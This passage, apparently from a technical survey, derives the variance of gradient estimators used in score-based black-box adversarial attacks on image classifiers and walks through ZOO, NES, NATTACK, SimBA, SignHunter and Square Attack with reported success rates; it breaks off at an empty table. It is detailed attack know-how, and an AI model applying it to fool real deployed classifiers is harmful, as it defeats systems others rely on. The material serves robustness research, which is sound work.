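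Here $f(x)$ is the attack loss at image $x$, $d$ is the number of input values, and $g$ is the true gradient of $f$ at $x$, with length $|g|$. A probe is the image $x + \sigma u$, where the direction $u$ has $d$ entries drawn independently from the standard normal distribution and the smoothing radius $\sigma$ scales the step.

### From an average loss to a gradient

The derivation starts from the average loss over all possible probes, which researchers call the smoothed loss:

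$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma u)] = \int f(z)\, \pi(z \mid x)\, dz$$

Here $z$ is the probe and $\pi(z \mid x)$ is its probability density, a Gaussian centred on the current image. The gradient of this average follows in four steps.

1. Differentiate with respect to $x$. Inside the integral, $x$ appears only in the density, so $\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\, \nabla_x \pi(z \mid x)\, dz$. Nobody has to differentiate $f$.
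2. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, replace $\nabla_x \pi$ with $\pi\, \nabla_x \log \pi$. The integral is now an average over probes again: $\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(z)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(z \mid x)]$.
3. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is $-|z - x|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(z - x)/\sigma^2$.
4. Because $z - x = \sigma u$, this gradient is $u/\sigma$.

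The result is the evolution-strategies identity:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma u)\, u]$$

An attacker can't compute the expectation exactly, but can average over $n$ random probes. That gives the one-point estimate:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x + \sigma u_i)\, u_i$$

Each probe contributes its direction multiplied by its loss. Directions with higher losses get more weight, so the average tends to point toward higher loss, and the attacker steps the opposite way. The identity holds even where $f$ has no gradient, as when the strongest rival class changes and the slope of the margin loss jumps. However, the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed loss, not of $f$. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Hybrid Gradient Descent*, make the same distinction for a similar estimate and note that the smoothing radius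 controls the gap between the two gradients.

Ilyas and colleagues brought this identity into adversarial attacks under the name natural evolution strategies (NES). The name is a little loose, as Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) point out in a footnote to *AdvFlow*. A natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the search distribution is to its parameters, and the attack papers leave out that multiplication. The omission makes little difference here because both gradients point in the same direction. In *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies*, Sun, Schaul and colleagues (2009) derived the matrix for Gaussian distributions. When $\sigma$ is fixed and only the centre moves, it reduces to the identity matrix divided by $\sigma^2$, so the natural gradient is $\sigma^2$ times the ordinary one.

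### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the average alone

Suppose the attacker subtracts a number $b$ from every loss before multiplying by the direction. The average contribution of one probe becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[(f(x + \sigma u) - b)\, u] = \nabla F_\sigma(x) - \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[b\, u]$$

If $b$ is independent of $u$, then $\mathbb{E}[b\,u] = \mathbb{E}[b]\, \mathbb{E}[u]$. The directions average to zero, so the extra term is zero. Sun and colleagues reach the same result from the integral. Subtracting a constant from the loss lowers its average by that constant at every $x$, so the gradient doesn't change.

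The proof doesn't require $b$ to be constant. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), which is about training language models with rewards, allows the baseline to be random and to depend on the prompt, as long as it is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. For an attacker, $b$ may therefore depend on the current image and any earlier probe, but not on the probe whose loss it corrects.

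Estimating a gradient from scores is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries random actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the two as the same problem, with the random probe as the action and the loss in place of the reward. Much of the theory of baselines from reinforcement learning therefore applies directly to gradient estimation.

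### How much noise a bad baseline adds

The variance shows why the subtraction is worth making. Assume that the loss is linear near the current image, so that $f(x + \sigma u) = f(x) + \sigma\, g \cdot u$. A single probe with baseline $b$ gives the estimate

$$\hat g = \left(\frac{f(x) - b}{\sigma} + g \cdot u\right) u$$

Its average is $g$. Its total variance is the expected squared distance from that average, or $\mathbb{E}|\hat g|^2 - |g|^2$. Expanding the square gives

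$$\mathbb{E}|\hat g|^2 = \frac{(f(x) - b)^2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}|u|^2 + \frac{2(f(x) - b)}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[(g \cdot u)|u|^2] + \mathbb{E}[(g \cdot u)^2 |u|^2]$$

Since each of the $d$ entries of $u$ has variance 1, $\mathbb{E}|u|^2 = d$. The middle expectation is zero because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely and cancel. For the last one, turn the axes so that $g$ lies along the first. Then $(g \cdot u)^2 = |g|^2 u_1^2$, and multiplying $u_1^2$ by $|u|^2$ gives $u_1^4$, which averages 3, plus $d - 1$ products that each average 1. The total is $(d + 2)|g|^2$. Subtracting $|g|^2$ leaves

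$$\text{total variance per probe} = \frac{d\,(f(x) - b)^2}{\sigma^2} + (d + 1)|g|^2$$

We call the term containing $b$ the offset term and $(d+1)|g|^2$ the sampling term. The sampling term comes from testing one random direction out of $d$ and does not depend on $b$. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives the same expression, divided by the number of probes, for a linear loss with $b = f(x)$.

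A 32×32 colour image has $d = 3072$ values. If $f(x) = 5$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $|g| = 10$, the offset term with no baseline is $3072 \times 25 / 0.0001$, or about $7.7 \times 10^8$. The sampling term is $3073 \times 100$, or about $3.1 \times 10^5$. Setting $b = f(x)$ removes the offset term and reduces the total variance by a factor of about 2,500.

The factor is so large because almost all of each probe's loss is a constant offset of 5. A random step of this size changes the loss by about $\sigma |g| = 0.1$, so most probes return a loss between 4.8 and 5.2. The one-point estimate multiplies each direction by the whole loss, although only about 2% of it depends on the direction. The offset's contribution averages to zero, but slowly. Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the variance by $n$, so the attacker would need about 7.7 million probes to bring the typical error down to the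 length of the gradient, compared with 3,073 when $b = f(x)$.

Reducing the smoothing radius $\sigma$ to 0.001 multiplies the offset term by 100 and leaves the sampling term unchanged. Berahas and colleagues describe this effect when they write that the variance of the one-point estimate explodes as $\sigma$ approaches zero, and *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) gives the same reason for subtracting the loss at the current point. Increasing $\sigma$ is not a practical fix either, because the two terms become equal only at about $\sigma = 0.5$, where every value typically changes by half the full brightness range.

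### Offsets and the choice of loss

The offset term also depends on the attack loss. The losses $p$ and $\log p$ have parallel gradients, since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. Without a baseline, the ratio of the offset's size to the gradient's length is $p / |\nabla p| = 1/|\nabla \log p|$ for the raw probability and $|\log p| / |\nabla \log p|$ for the log-probability. Taking the logarithm therefore multiplies the offset term by $(\log p)^2$, after allowing for gradient length.

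With logits of 8, 3 and 1, the untargeted loss $\log p_y$ is $-0.0076$, so the logarithm makes the offset term about 17,000 times smaller. When $p_y$ is close to 1, $\log p_y$ is roughly $p_y - 1$, so taking the logarithm amounts to subtracting a baseline of 1. For a targeted attack on the third class, $\log p_t$ is about $-7$, so the logarithm makes the offset term 49 times larger. Both effects disappear if the attacker subtracts $f(x)$. They don't explain why ZOO needed a logarithm, because ZOO estimates gradients from differences between losses, which have no offset. But a test that compared losses using one-point estimates would partly measure how far each loss is from zero.

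With a margin loss, by contrast, the baseline matters most at the start of an attack. The loss approaches zero near the decision boundary, so its offset term shrinks as the attack gets closer.

### The best constant baseline

For a loss of any shape, the variance is quadratic in $b$. The average estimate doesn't depend on $b$, so minimising the variance means minimising $\mathbb{E}[(f(x + \sigma u) - b)^2 |u|^2]$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

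$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma u)\, |u|^2]}{\mathbb{E}[|u|^2]}$$

Sun and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for natural gradients, and *KL for a KL* (2026) gives a short version for policy gradients. In each case, the best baseline is an average of the loss that gives more weight to samples that would move the estimate further.

For a linear loss, $b^*$ equals $f(x)$ exactly, by the same symmetry that removed the middle term above. Curvature changes the answer. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and the loss is quadratic near $x$, then

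$$F_\sigma(x) = f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, H \qquad\quad b^* = f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, H \left(1 + \tfrac{2}{d}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\, H$ is the sum of the curvatures along all $d$ axes. With thousands of dimensions, $2/d$ is negligible, and the best constant is very nearly the average loss of the probes.

That average can differ noticeably from $f(x)$. If the loss in the example also has a curvature of 1 in every direction, each probe's loss rises by $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2|u|^2$. In 3,072 dimensions $|u|^2$ stays close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78, so the increase is about 0.154, give or take 0.004. This nearly constant increase is larger than the 0.1 by which the slope typically changes the loss. It raises the total variance per probe from 307,300 to about 1.03 million with $b = f(x)$, but only to about 307,800 with $b^*$.

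*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) tested these two baselines on four synthetic problems with 5,000 dimensions. The loss fell much faster in runs that subtracted an average of the probes' losses than in runs that subtracted the loss at the current point, and this change accounted for most of the method's gain. The method estimates second derivatives as well as the gradient, so the size of the gain may not carry over to an attack that needs only the gradient, but the advantage of subtracting the average is consistent with the algebra.

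### Four baselines an attacker can compute

The attacker doesn't know $b^*$ and has to build a baseline from queries. The simplest is the loss at the current image, which gives the forward difference:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \left[f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x)\right]$$

Using the loss at the current image as the baseline takes one extra query, shared by all $n$ probes. An attacker who has already submitted that image to check for success needs no extra query.

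An attacker who wants to avoid the extra query can subtract the batch mean $\bar f$, the average loss of the $n$ probes themselves. This baseline isn't independent of the probes, because each probe's loss makes up $1/n$ of the mean. The dependence removes the same fraction of the gradient:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[(f_i - \bar f)\, u_i] = \nabla F_\sigma(x) - \frac{1}{n} \nabla F_\sigma(x) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) \nabla F_\sigma(x)$$

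where $f_i$ is short for $f(x + \sigma u_i)$. With 50 probes the estimate is 2% too short on average, and with two probes it is half the right length. With a single probe, the loss and its mean are the same number and the estimate is always zero.

The leave-one-out mean avoids the shrinkage by giving each probe its own baseline, the average loss of the other $n - 1$ probes. That average is independent of $u_i$, so the estimate is unbiased. *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning* uses it to tune language models without gradients; *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the formula simplifies. Since the other losses sum to $n\bar f - f_i$,

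$$f_i - \frac{n \bar f - f_i}{n - 1} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

The leave-one-out estimate is therefore the batch-mean estimate multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, so in any given batch the two point in the same direction. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* finds the same factor between two algorithms for training language models and observes that in practice the step size absorbs it.

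The leave-one-out mean also gives the same variance as the forward difference when the loss is linear and both use $n$ queries. The leave-one-out estimate is then the sample covariance matrix of the directions multiplied by $g$, and a standard result for such matrices gives a total variance of $(d+1)|g|^2/(n-1)$. The forward difference has the same total variance because it uses one query on the current image and the other $n - 1$ on directions.

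A baseline adds a little noise when $f(x)$ is almost zero, because there is almost no offset to remove and the leave-one-out mean has random error. For a linear loss, this happens when $|f(x)|$ is below about $\sigma|g|/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.014 in the example with 50 probes. The baseline increases the variance by at most about 2% in that example. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that a regularised leave-one-out baseline doesn't change the expected direction and reduces the variance whenever the baseline is informative.

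The z-score goes one step further. It subtracts the batch mean and then divides by $s$, the standard deviation of the batch's losses:

$$\hat f_i = \frac{f_i - \bar f}{s}$$

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses these values in place of the raw losses. Dividing by the same $s$ for every probe in the batch changes the length of the estimate but not its direction. The advantage for the attacker is that the length no longer depends on the units of the loss. For a linear loss, $s$ is about $\sigma |g|$, so the estimate is roughly $g / (\sigma |g|)$ plus noise. If the gradient becomes ten times steeper, $s$ grows tenfold and the typical step stays the same.

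This fits Li and colleagues' report that z-scoring stabilised their attack and let it converge with a constant step size. Z-scoring also makes the attack unaffected by multiplying the loss by a positive constant or adding a constant to it. The changing factor $1/p$ between the gradients of $\log p$ and $p$ therefore has little effect on the length of a z-scored step. Z-scoring works poorly where the loss is nearly flat. If the probes' losses differ only by rounding errors, $s$ is tiny, and dividing by it turns those errors into a full-size step. If the losses don't differ at all, $s$ is zero and the z-score is undefined.

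Baselines can also come from earlier steps. *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?* (2025) describes residual feedback, which uses information from the previous iteration to reduce variance with only one new query per step. Subtracting the previous probe's loss keeps the estimate unbiased because that loss was fixed before the new direction was drawn. If the image has barely changed since the previous step, the total variance is about $(2d + 1)|g|^2$ per query. A forward difference with one direction has half that variance but uses twice as many queries, so the two methods have about the same variance for the same number of queries.

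### What antithetic pairs cancel

An antithetic pair replaces the baseline with a second probe on the opposite side of the image:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i$$

With $m$ pairs, this takes $2m$ queries. Ilyas and colleagues use it in their attack. The formula in their text looks like the one-point estimate, but they draw half the directions at random and use the negatives of those directions for the other half, so the sum subtracts the losses in pairs.

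To see what cancels, expand the loss around the current image:

$$f(x \pm \sigma u) = f(x) \pm \sigma\, g \cdot u + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, u^\top H u \pm \cdots$$

The offset $f(x)$ and the curvature term are the same on both sides, so the subtraction removes them. The slope term changes sign, so it remains, along with error terms of third order and higher. A forward difference removes only $f(x)$.

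Forward differences and pairs are equally biased, since both estimates have mean $\nabla F_\sigma(x)$. Random directions come in either sign with equal probability, so the curvature errors in forward differences cancel over many probes, whereas in a pair they cancel immediately. Pairs therefore have lower variance per direction, but the attacker can test fewer directions with the same number of queries. A hundred queries cover 99 directions with forward differences and 50 with pairs.

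The table compares the estimates at 100 queries in the example above, for a linear loss and for a curved loss with a curvature of 1 in every direction. For scale, the squared length of the true gradient is 100.

| Estimate | Directions tested | Total variance, linear loss | Total variance, curved loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point, nothing subtracted | 100 | 7.7 million | 8.2 million |
| Forward difference | 99 | 3,104 | 10,439 |
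| Leave-one-out mean | 100 | 3,104 | 3,109 |
| Antithetic pairs | 50 | 6,146 | 6,146 |

On the linear loss, pairs have nearly twice the variance of forward differences because they test about half as many directions. Pairs do better on the curved loss. The change happens roughly where the average shift from curvature, $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, H$, exceeds the typical change from the slope, $\sigma |g|$. In the example, these are 0.154 and 0.1. Halving the smoothing radius would reduce them to 0.038 and 0.05, so forward differences would do better again.

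The leave-one-out mean does best in both columns, but the curved example favors it because the curvature is spread evenly. Every probe's loss then rises by about the same amount, and subtracting an average removes nearly all of that rise. If the same total curvature lay along a single direction, the rise would vary widely between probes, and the leave-one-out variance would be nearly 18,000, while the variance for pairs would stay at 6,146. Which estimate is better therefore depends on the shape of the loss around the image, and for a real classifier that can't be determined by algebra alone.

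### Random signs instead of Gaussian directions

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is an older method that uses antithetic pairs but chooses the direction $v$ differently. Each entry of $v$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so a probe moves every input value by the same amount. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned SPSA into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, using the logit margin as the loss.

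SPSA as originally written divides the difference in loss by each entry of the direction, while the evolution-strategies estimate multiplies by it. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for avoiding Gaussian directions, since a normal variable is often close to zero and its reciprocal has no finite variance. The problem doesn't arise if the entries are $+1$ and $-1$, for which dividing and multiplying are the same, or if the attacker multiplies by the Gaussian entries instead.

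The variance is almost the same too. Every random-sign direction has a squared length of exactly $d$, so for a linear loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,|(g \cdot v)\, v|^2 - |g|^2 = d\,|g|^2 - |g|^2 = (d - 1)|g|^2$$

compared with $(d + 1)|g|^2$ for Gaussian directions. With 3,072 values, that is a difference of less than 0.1%. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA produced adversarial examples reliably, but they thought the choice of gradient-free optimiser relatively unimportant, and for the choice of direction the algebra agrees.

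### Choosing the smoothing radius

Once the offset is removed, the smoothing radius $\sigma$ no longer affects the variance of the gradient estimate if the loss is linear and the scores are exact. In practice, the loss is curved, which favors a smaller $\sigma$, and the scores contain errors, which favor a larger one.

The smoothed loss approximates the real loss poorly when $\sigma$ is large. For a smooth loss, their gradients differ by about $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \nabla(\mathrm{tr}\, H)$, so doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the gap. Reducing $\sigma$, however, amplifies errors in the scores. If each loss has an independent error with variance $\tau^2$, a pair's estimate has extra variance of $d\tau^2 / 2\sigma^2$, which quadruples when $\sigma$ is halved. Forward differences are more sensitive to these errors than pairs for the same number of queries, because they subtract one noisy measurement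 of $f(x)$ from every probe, and any error in it has the same effect as a wrong baseline.

Berahas and colleagues turned this trade-off into a rule. Suppose every score-based loss is within $\eta$ of its true value, and let $\lambda$ limit how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. They show that

$$|\nabla F_\sigma(x) - g| \le \sqrt{d}\, \lambda \sigma + \frac{\sqrt{d}\, \eta}{\sigma}$$

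The right-hand side is smallest at $\sigma = \sqrt{\eta / \lambda}$. If $\lambda = 1$, this radius $\sigma$ is 0.001 when the error $\eta$ is one millionth and 0.1 when the error is 0.01. These are worst-case values, and a score-only attacker rarely knows $\lambda$. The square root is the useful part because scores 10,000 times less precise need a radius only 100 times larger.

By the same analysis, no choice of radius guarantees an accurate estimate when $|g|$ falls below a multiple of $\sqrt{\lambda \eta}$. This is a problem for losses that go flat. Dividing a loss by 100 makes its gradient 100 times smaller, but if the error in the loss stays the same size, the threshold becomes only 10 times smaller. The gradient is therefore less likely to fall below the threshold for a loss that is steep at the start of an attack, such as the logit margin.

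In practice, attackers set $\sigma$ by trial. Li and colleagues used a grid search and ran most of their experiments at $\sigma = 0.1$, but they add the noise before mapping the values into the pixel range, so this figure isn't comparable with a radius measured in pixels. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rate of the NES attack from 5.1% to 22.8%. A defender who adds noise to each query gives the attacker a reason to increase $\sigma$, but these failures limit how far the attacker can increase it.

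### How far a few random directions can point the right way

Removing the offset leaves the sampling term, which is large. With $n$ directions and a linear loss, the expected squared error is $(d+1)|g|^2/n$, so an error smaller than the gradient's length takes more than $d$ directions. Berahas and colleagues checked this by simulation in 32 dimensions, with 10,000 trials for each number of directions. With one direction, the error was never smaller than the gradient's length. With 128 directions, four times the dimension, it was below half that length in only about half the trials.

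They concluded that random directions have no advantage over measuring one coordinate at a time, at least for standard optimisation methods such as line search. By their criterion, an attacker who estimates a gradient from 50 directions in 268,203 dimensions learns almost nothing about it. Yet such attacks succeed with far fewer queries than measuring every coordinate of one gradient would take.

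The criterion penalises an estimate for being too long as well as for pointing the wrong way. An attacker can correct the length through the step size, so what matters is the angle. The estimate's component along $g$ is about $|g|$, and its expected squared length is $|g|^2(1 + (d+1)/n)$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d+1)/n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \quad \text{when } n \ll d$$

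With 50 directions, this is 0.13 for a 32×32 colour image and 0.014 for a 299×299 one. A step using the estimated gradient lowers a linear loss by that fraction of the reduction from an equally long step using the exact gradient. Without a baseline, the fraction in the running example would be another 50 times smaller.

A cosine of 0.014 is an angle of more than 89 degrees, but the errors of successive steps are independent and partly cancel. If the gradient stays the same and each step is proportional to its estimate, the total movement after $T$ steps equals the movement from one estimate with $nT$ directions, and its cosine with the gradient is about $\sqrt{nT/d}$. Under those assumptions, 100 steps using 50 directions each work as well as one step using 5,000. The real gradient changes as the image moves, so taking more steps has the advantage that later probes measure the slope at the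 current image. Ilyas and colleagues' median of 11,550 queries is enough for 5,775 pairs, which would give a cosine of about 0.15 if the gradient never changed.

Making the directions exactly perpendicular helps mainly when there are many of them. For a linear loss, $d$ perpendicular directions give an exact estimate, while $d$ Gaussian directions give one whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.71. Fifty random directions in thousands of dimensions are already almost perpendicular. A larger gain has to come from searching fewer dimensions or from using information about the gradient from earlier steps or other models.

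### What survives when only the sign is used

Under a limit on the largest pixel change, Ilyas and colleagues use only the sign of each component of the estimate. The signs don't depend on the estimate's length, so the factor $1/\sigma$, the batch mean's shrinkage and the division in the z-score have no effect, and the batch mean and leave-one-out mean give the same result.

The noise doesn't disappear. For a linear loss without an offset, each component of the estimate has a standard deviation of about $|g|/\sqrt{n}$, while a typical component of the gradient is only $|g|/\sqrt{d}$. If the noise is roughly normal, the chance that a typical component has the correct sign is

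$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.4 \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50 directions and 3,072 values, about 55% of the signs are correct. With 268,203 values it is 50.5%, which still means about 2,900 more correct signs than wrong ones.

Large components of the gradient are more likely to have the correct sign than small ones, and they also matter more to the loss. Adding up over all the components, a step that moves every value by $\alpha$ lowers the loss by about

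$$\alpha\, |g| \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

The cosine between the sign step and the gradient is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times $\sqrt{n/d}$. Discarding the sizes reduces the alignment by only about a fifth, as long as the gradient isn't dominated by a few components. With 50 directions, $|g| = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, each step would lower the loss by about 0.56. If the loss stayed linear and no value reached its limit, closing a margin of 5 would take nine steps.

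The baseline matters as much here as before. Without it, the offset of 5 raises the noise in each component fifty-fold, and the share of correct signs in the 32×32 example falls from 55% to 50.1%. The same step would lower the loss by only about 0.011.

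## How attack methods use the loss, and how they compare in tests

Attack methods can use the same loss differently. Some multiply each probe's direction by the loss value, while others check only whether the loss went down. Many differences between losses don't affect the second kind, which depends only on which of two images has the lower loss.

### Values, signs and ranks

ZOO, NES and NATTACK use the numerical differences between losses. NES takes a sign at the end, but only after adding up directions weighted by their losses, so changing the loss values can still change the step. SimBA, SignHunter and Square Attack propose a change and keep it if the loss falls, so they use only the sign of a difference. Other methods, such as the evolution strategy CMA-ES, rank a batch of candidates by loss and move towards the best ones.

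The logarithm preserves order, so accept-or-reject searches on $p_y$ and $\log p_y$ keep the same changes and finish with the same image if they start from the same image and try the same proposals. The same is true for $-p_t$ and $-\log p_t$. It is also true for any other method that uses only the ranks of the loss values.

This isn't true of the two margins, because the probability margin depends on the difference between two probabilities, while the log-probability margin depends on their ratio. A proposal can therefore lower one margin while raising the other. In this example, many low-probability classes share the remaining probability.

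| | Original class | Strongest rival | Probability margin | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.71 |
| Proposal A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 3.00 |
| Proposal B | 0.92 | 0.075 | 0.845 | 2.51 |

A search on the probability margin accepts A and rejects B, while a search on the log-probability margin does the opposite. Proposal A moves probability from the two leading classes to the weak ones, which narrows the difference between the leaders but leaves the original class 20 times as probable as its rival instead of 15 times. The two margins can't disagree in this way when there are only two classes.

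Ignoring the size of a change wastes information, and for a linear loss the cost is easy to work out. Let $c$ be the change in loss along a random Gaussian direction, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and let $w$ be the weight the method gives that direction. Over $T$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the movement along the gradient adds up to about $T\,\mathbb{E}[wc]$, while the sideways errors partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt{T d\, \mathbb{E}[w^2]}$. When $T$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine between the total movement and the best direction is therefore about

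$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[wc]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}}\, \sqrt{\frac{T}{d}}$$

The number of queries needed to reach a given cosine is inversely proportional to the square of the first factor. The table shows this number relative to forward differences, which have a value of 1. Antithetic pairs need twice as many queries because they use two per direction.

| What the method uses | First factor | Relative number of queries |
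|---|---|---|
| Size of each change, forward differences | 1 | 1 |
| Size of each change, antithetic pairs | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of each change in a large batch | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Sign of each change, stepping backwards if the loss rose | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| Only the changes that lowered the loss | 0.56 | 3.14 |

The figure for ranks assumes that the weights decrease in equal steps from the best candidate to the worst. A method that averages only the better half of the candidates does no better than the last row.

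A search that keeps or discards each proposal needs about three times as many queries as forward differences if both draw their directions from the same distribution. Better directions can easily make up for the extra queries. The number of queries also grows in proportion to $d$, so searching 3,072 values instead of 268,203 would reduce the number by a factor of 87, if the smaller space still contains a good adversarial direction.

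### Methods that use the size of the change

Each iteration of ZOO picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates the slope of the loss along each one by nudging it up and down, and then updates them all with Adam. Evaluating the loss once more at the current image, without any nudge, gives the curvature along every chosen coordinate. Chen and colleagues tried dividing the slope by this curvature, as in Newton's method, but Adam was faster in all their tests on small images.

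To avoid searching every pixel of an ImageNet image, ZOO first optimises a 32×32 pattern and enlarges it to the full image by bilinear interpolation. On hard images it later moves to 64×64 and 128×128 patterns, where it picks coordinates more often from regions that have already changed a lot.

NES changes every pixel in every probe. It estimates the gradient from antithetic pairs, uses the signs of the estimate for one step of projected gradient descent, and repeats until the classifier predicts the target class or the query budget runs out. With a budget of $L$ queries and $N$ queries per estimate, the attacker gets $L/N$ steps. Ilyas and colleagues' pseudocode estimates the gradient of the target class's probability and then subtracts it, which, as written, would make the target less likely. The minus sign is right if the attacker estimates the gradient of a loss to minimize, such as $-p_t$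 or $-\log p_t$.

NATTACK looks for a probability distribution whose samples are likely to fool the classifier, and adjusts the mean of that distribution.

1. Draw 300 Gaussian samples around the current mean. For ImageNet, each sample is a 32×32 colour pattern.
2. Enlarge each pattern if necessary, squeeze its values into the range 0 to 1 with a hyperbolic tangent, and clip the difference from the original image to the limit.
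3. Submit the resulting images, compute the log-probability margin of each, and convert the losses to z-scores.
4. Multiply each sample's random direction by its z-score, average the results, and move the mean the opposite way.

NATTACK's default settings allow 600 rounds, or up to 180,000 queries per image. NES clips the image after each step, whereas NATTACK clips every probe before scoring it, so all its losses come from images that satisfy the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this makes their method more stable.

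### Methods that keep whatever lowers the loss

SimBA takes one small step at a time. It picks a direction from a set of mutually perpendicular ones, such as a change to a single pixel value, and tries a step forwards. If the loss doesn't fall, it tries a step backwards, and if that doesn't help either, it picks another direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the small steps are a weakness, and that no later step can undo a poor one because the directions are perpendicular.

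SignHunter (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) moves every pixel value to the edge of its permitted range from the start. It keeps a list of signs that determine whether each value sits $\varepsilon$ above or $\varepsilon$ below the original. It then flips the signs in a large block, keeps the flip if the loss falls, and continues with smaller and smaller blocks. The search uses only whether each flip lowered the loss, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly present it as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient.

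Square Attack also keeps values at the edges of their range, but it chooses the blocks at random. The version that limits the largest pixel change works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a random sign for each colour channel. Shift the values in the square by $2\varepsilon$ in that direction and clip them, so that they end $\varepsilon$ above or below the original, or at the limit of the valid pixel range.
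3. Submit the image, and keep the square if the margin loss is lower than the best so far.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop at the first success.

The only setting is the share of the image that the first squares cover. Over 10,000 iterations, this share halves eight times, after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. If the first squares cover 5% of a 299×299 image, their sides shrink from 67 pixels to 4.

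Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these shapes because convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, are especially sensitive to them. They also proved that random search drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero if the random updates meet certain conditions. The squares in the version above don't directly meet one of these conditions, so the evidence for that version is mainly experimental.

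### Historical results, 2017 to 2020

In the first tests of ZOO, Chen and colleagues compared it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the network, on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both attacks minimized the size of the perturbation instead of keeping it within a fixed limit.

| Images and goal | ZOO success | ZOO average $\ell_2$ distance | Full-access average $\ell_2$ distance | ZOO minutes per attack |
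|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, targeted | 98.9% | 1.99 | 2.01 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 96.8% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 3.95 |

The full-access attack succeeded every time, and ZOO found perturbations nearly as small. ZOO did less well on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images classified by Inception-v3, with 1,500 iterations per image. It needed an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the full-access attack. The iterations for each image measure 192,000 slopes, which takes about 384,000 queries.

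For a targeted test, Chen and colleagues chose a hard case, in which ZOO had to make Inception-v3 classify a bagel as a grand piano. The model initially gave "grand piano" a probability of 0.0006%. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It took 17,403 iterations without the weighted choice of coordinates, and it failed without the gradual increase in pattern size.

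In 2018, NES attacks with randomly chosen target classes succeeded 99.2% of the time on the same kind of network, with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues described NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient estimation. ZOO's 3.9 million queries are consistent with that claim, but that count comes from a single difficult image, and the test used a different measure of distance.

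In 2019, Li and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with all three methods against the same classifiers, most of which had a defence. The table gives success rates for the classifiers on which they tested all three. The limits are on the largest change to any pixel, except for input transformation, where the limit is an $\ell_2$ distance normalised by the number of pixels.

| Classifier | Images | Limit | ZOO | NES | NATTACK |
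|---|---|---|---|---|---|
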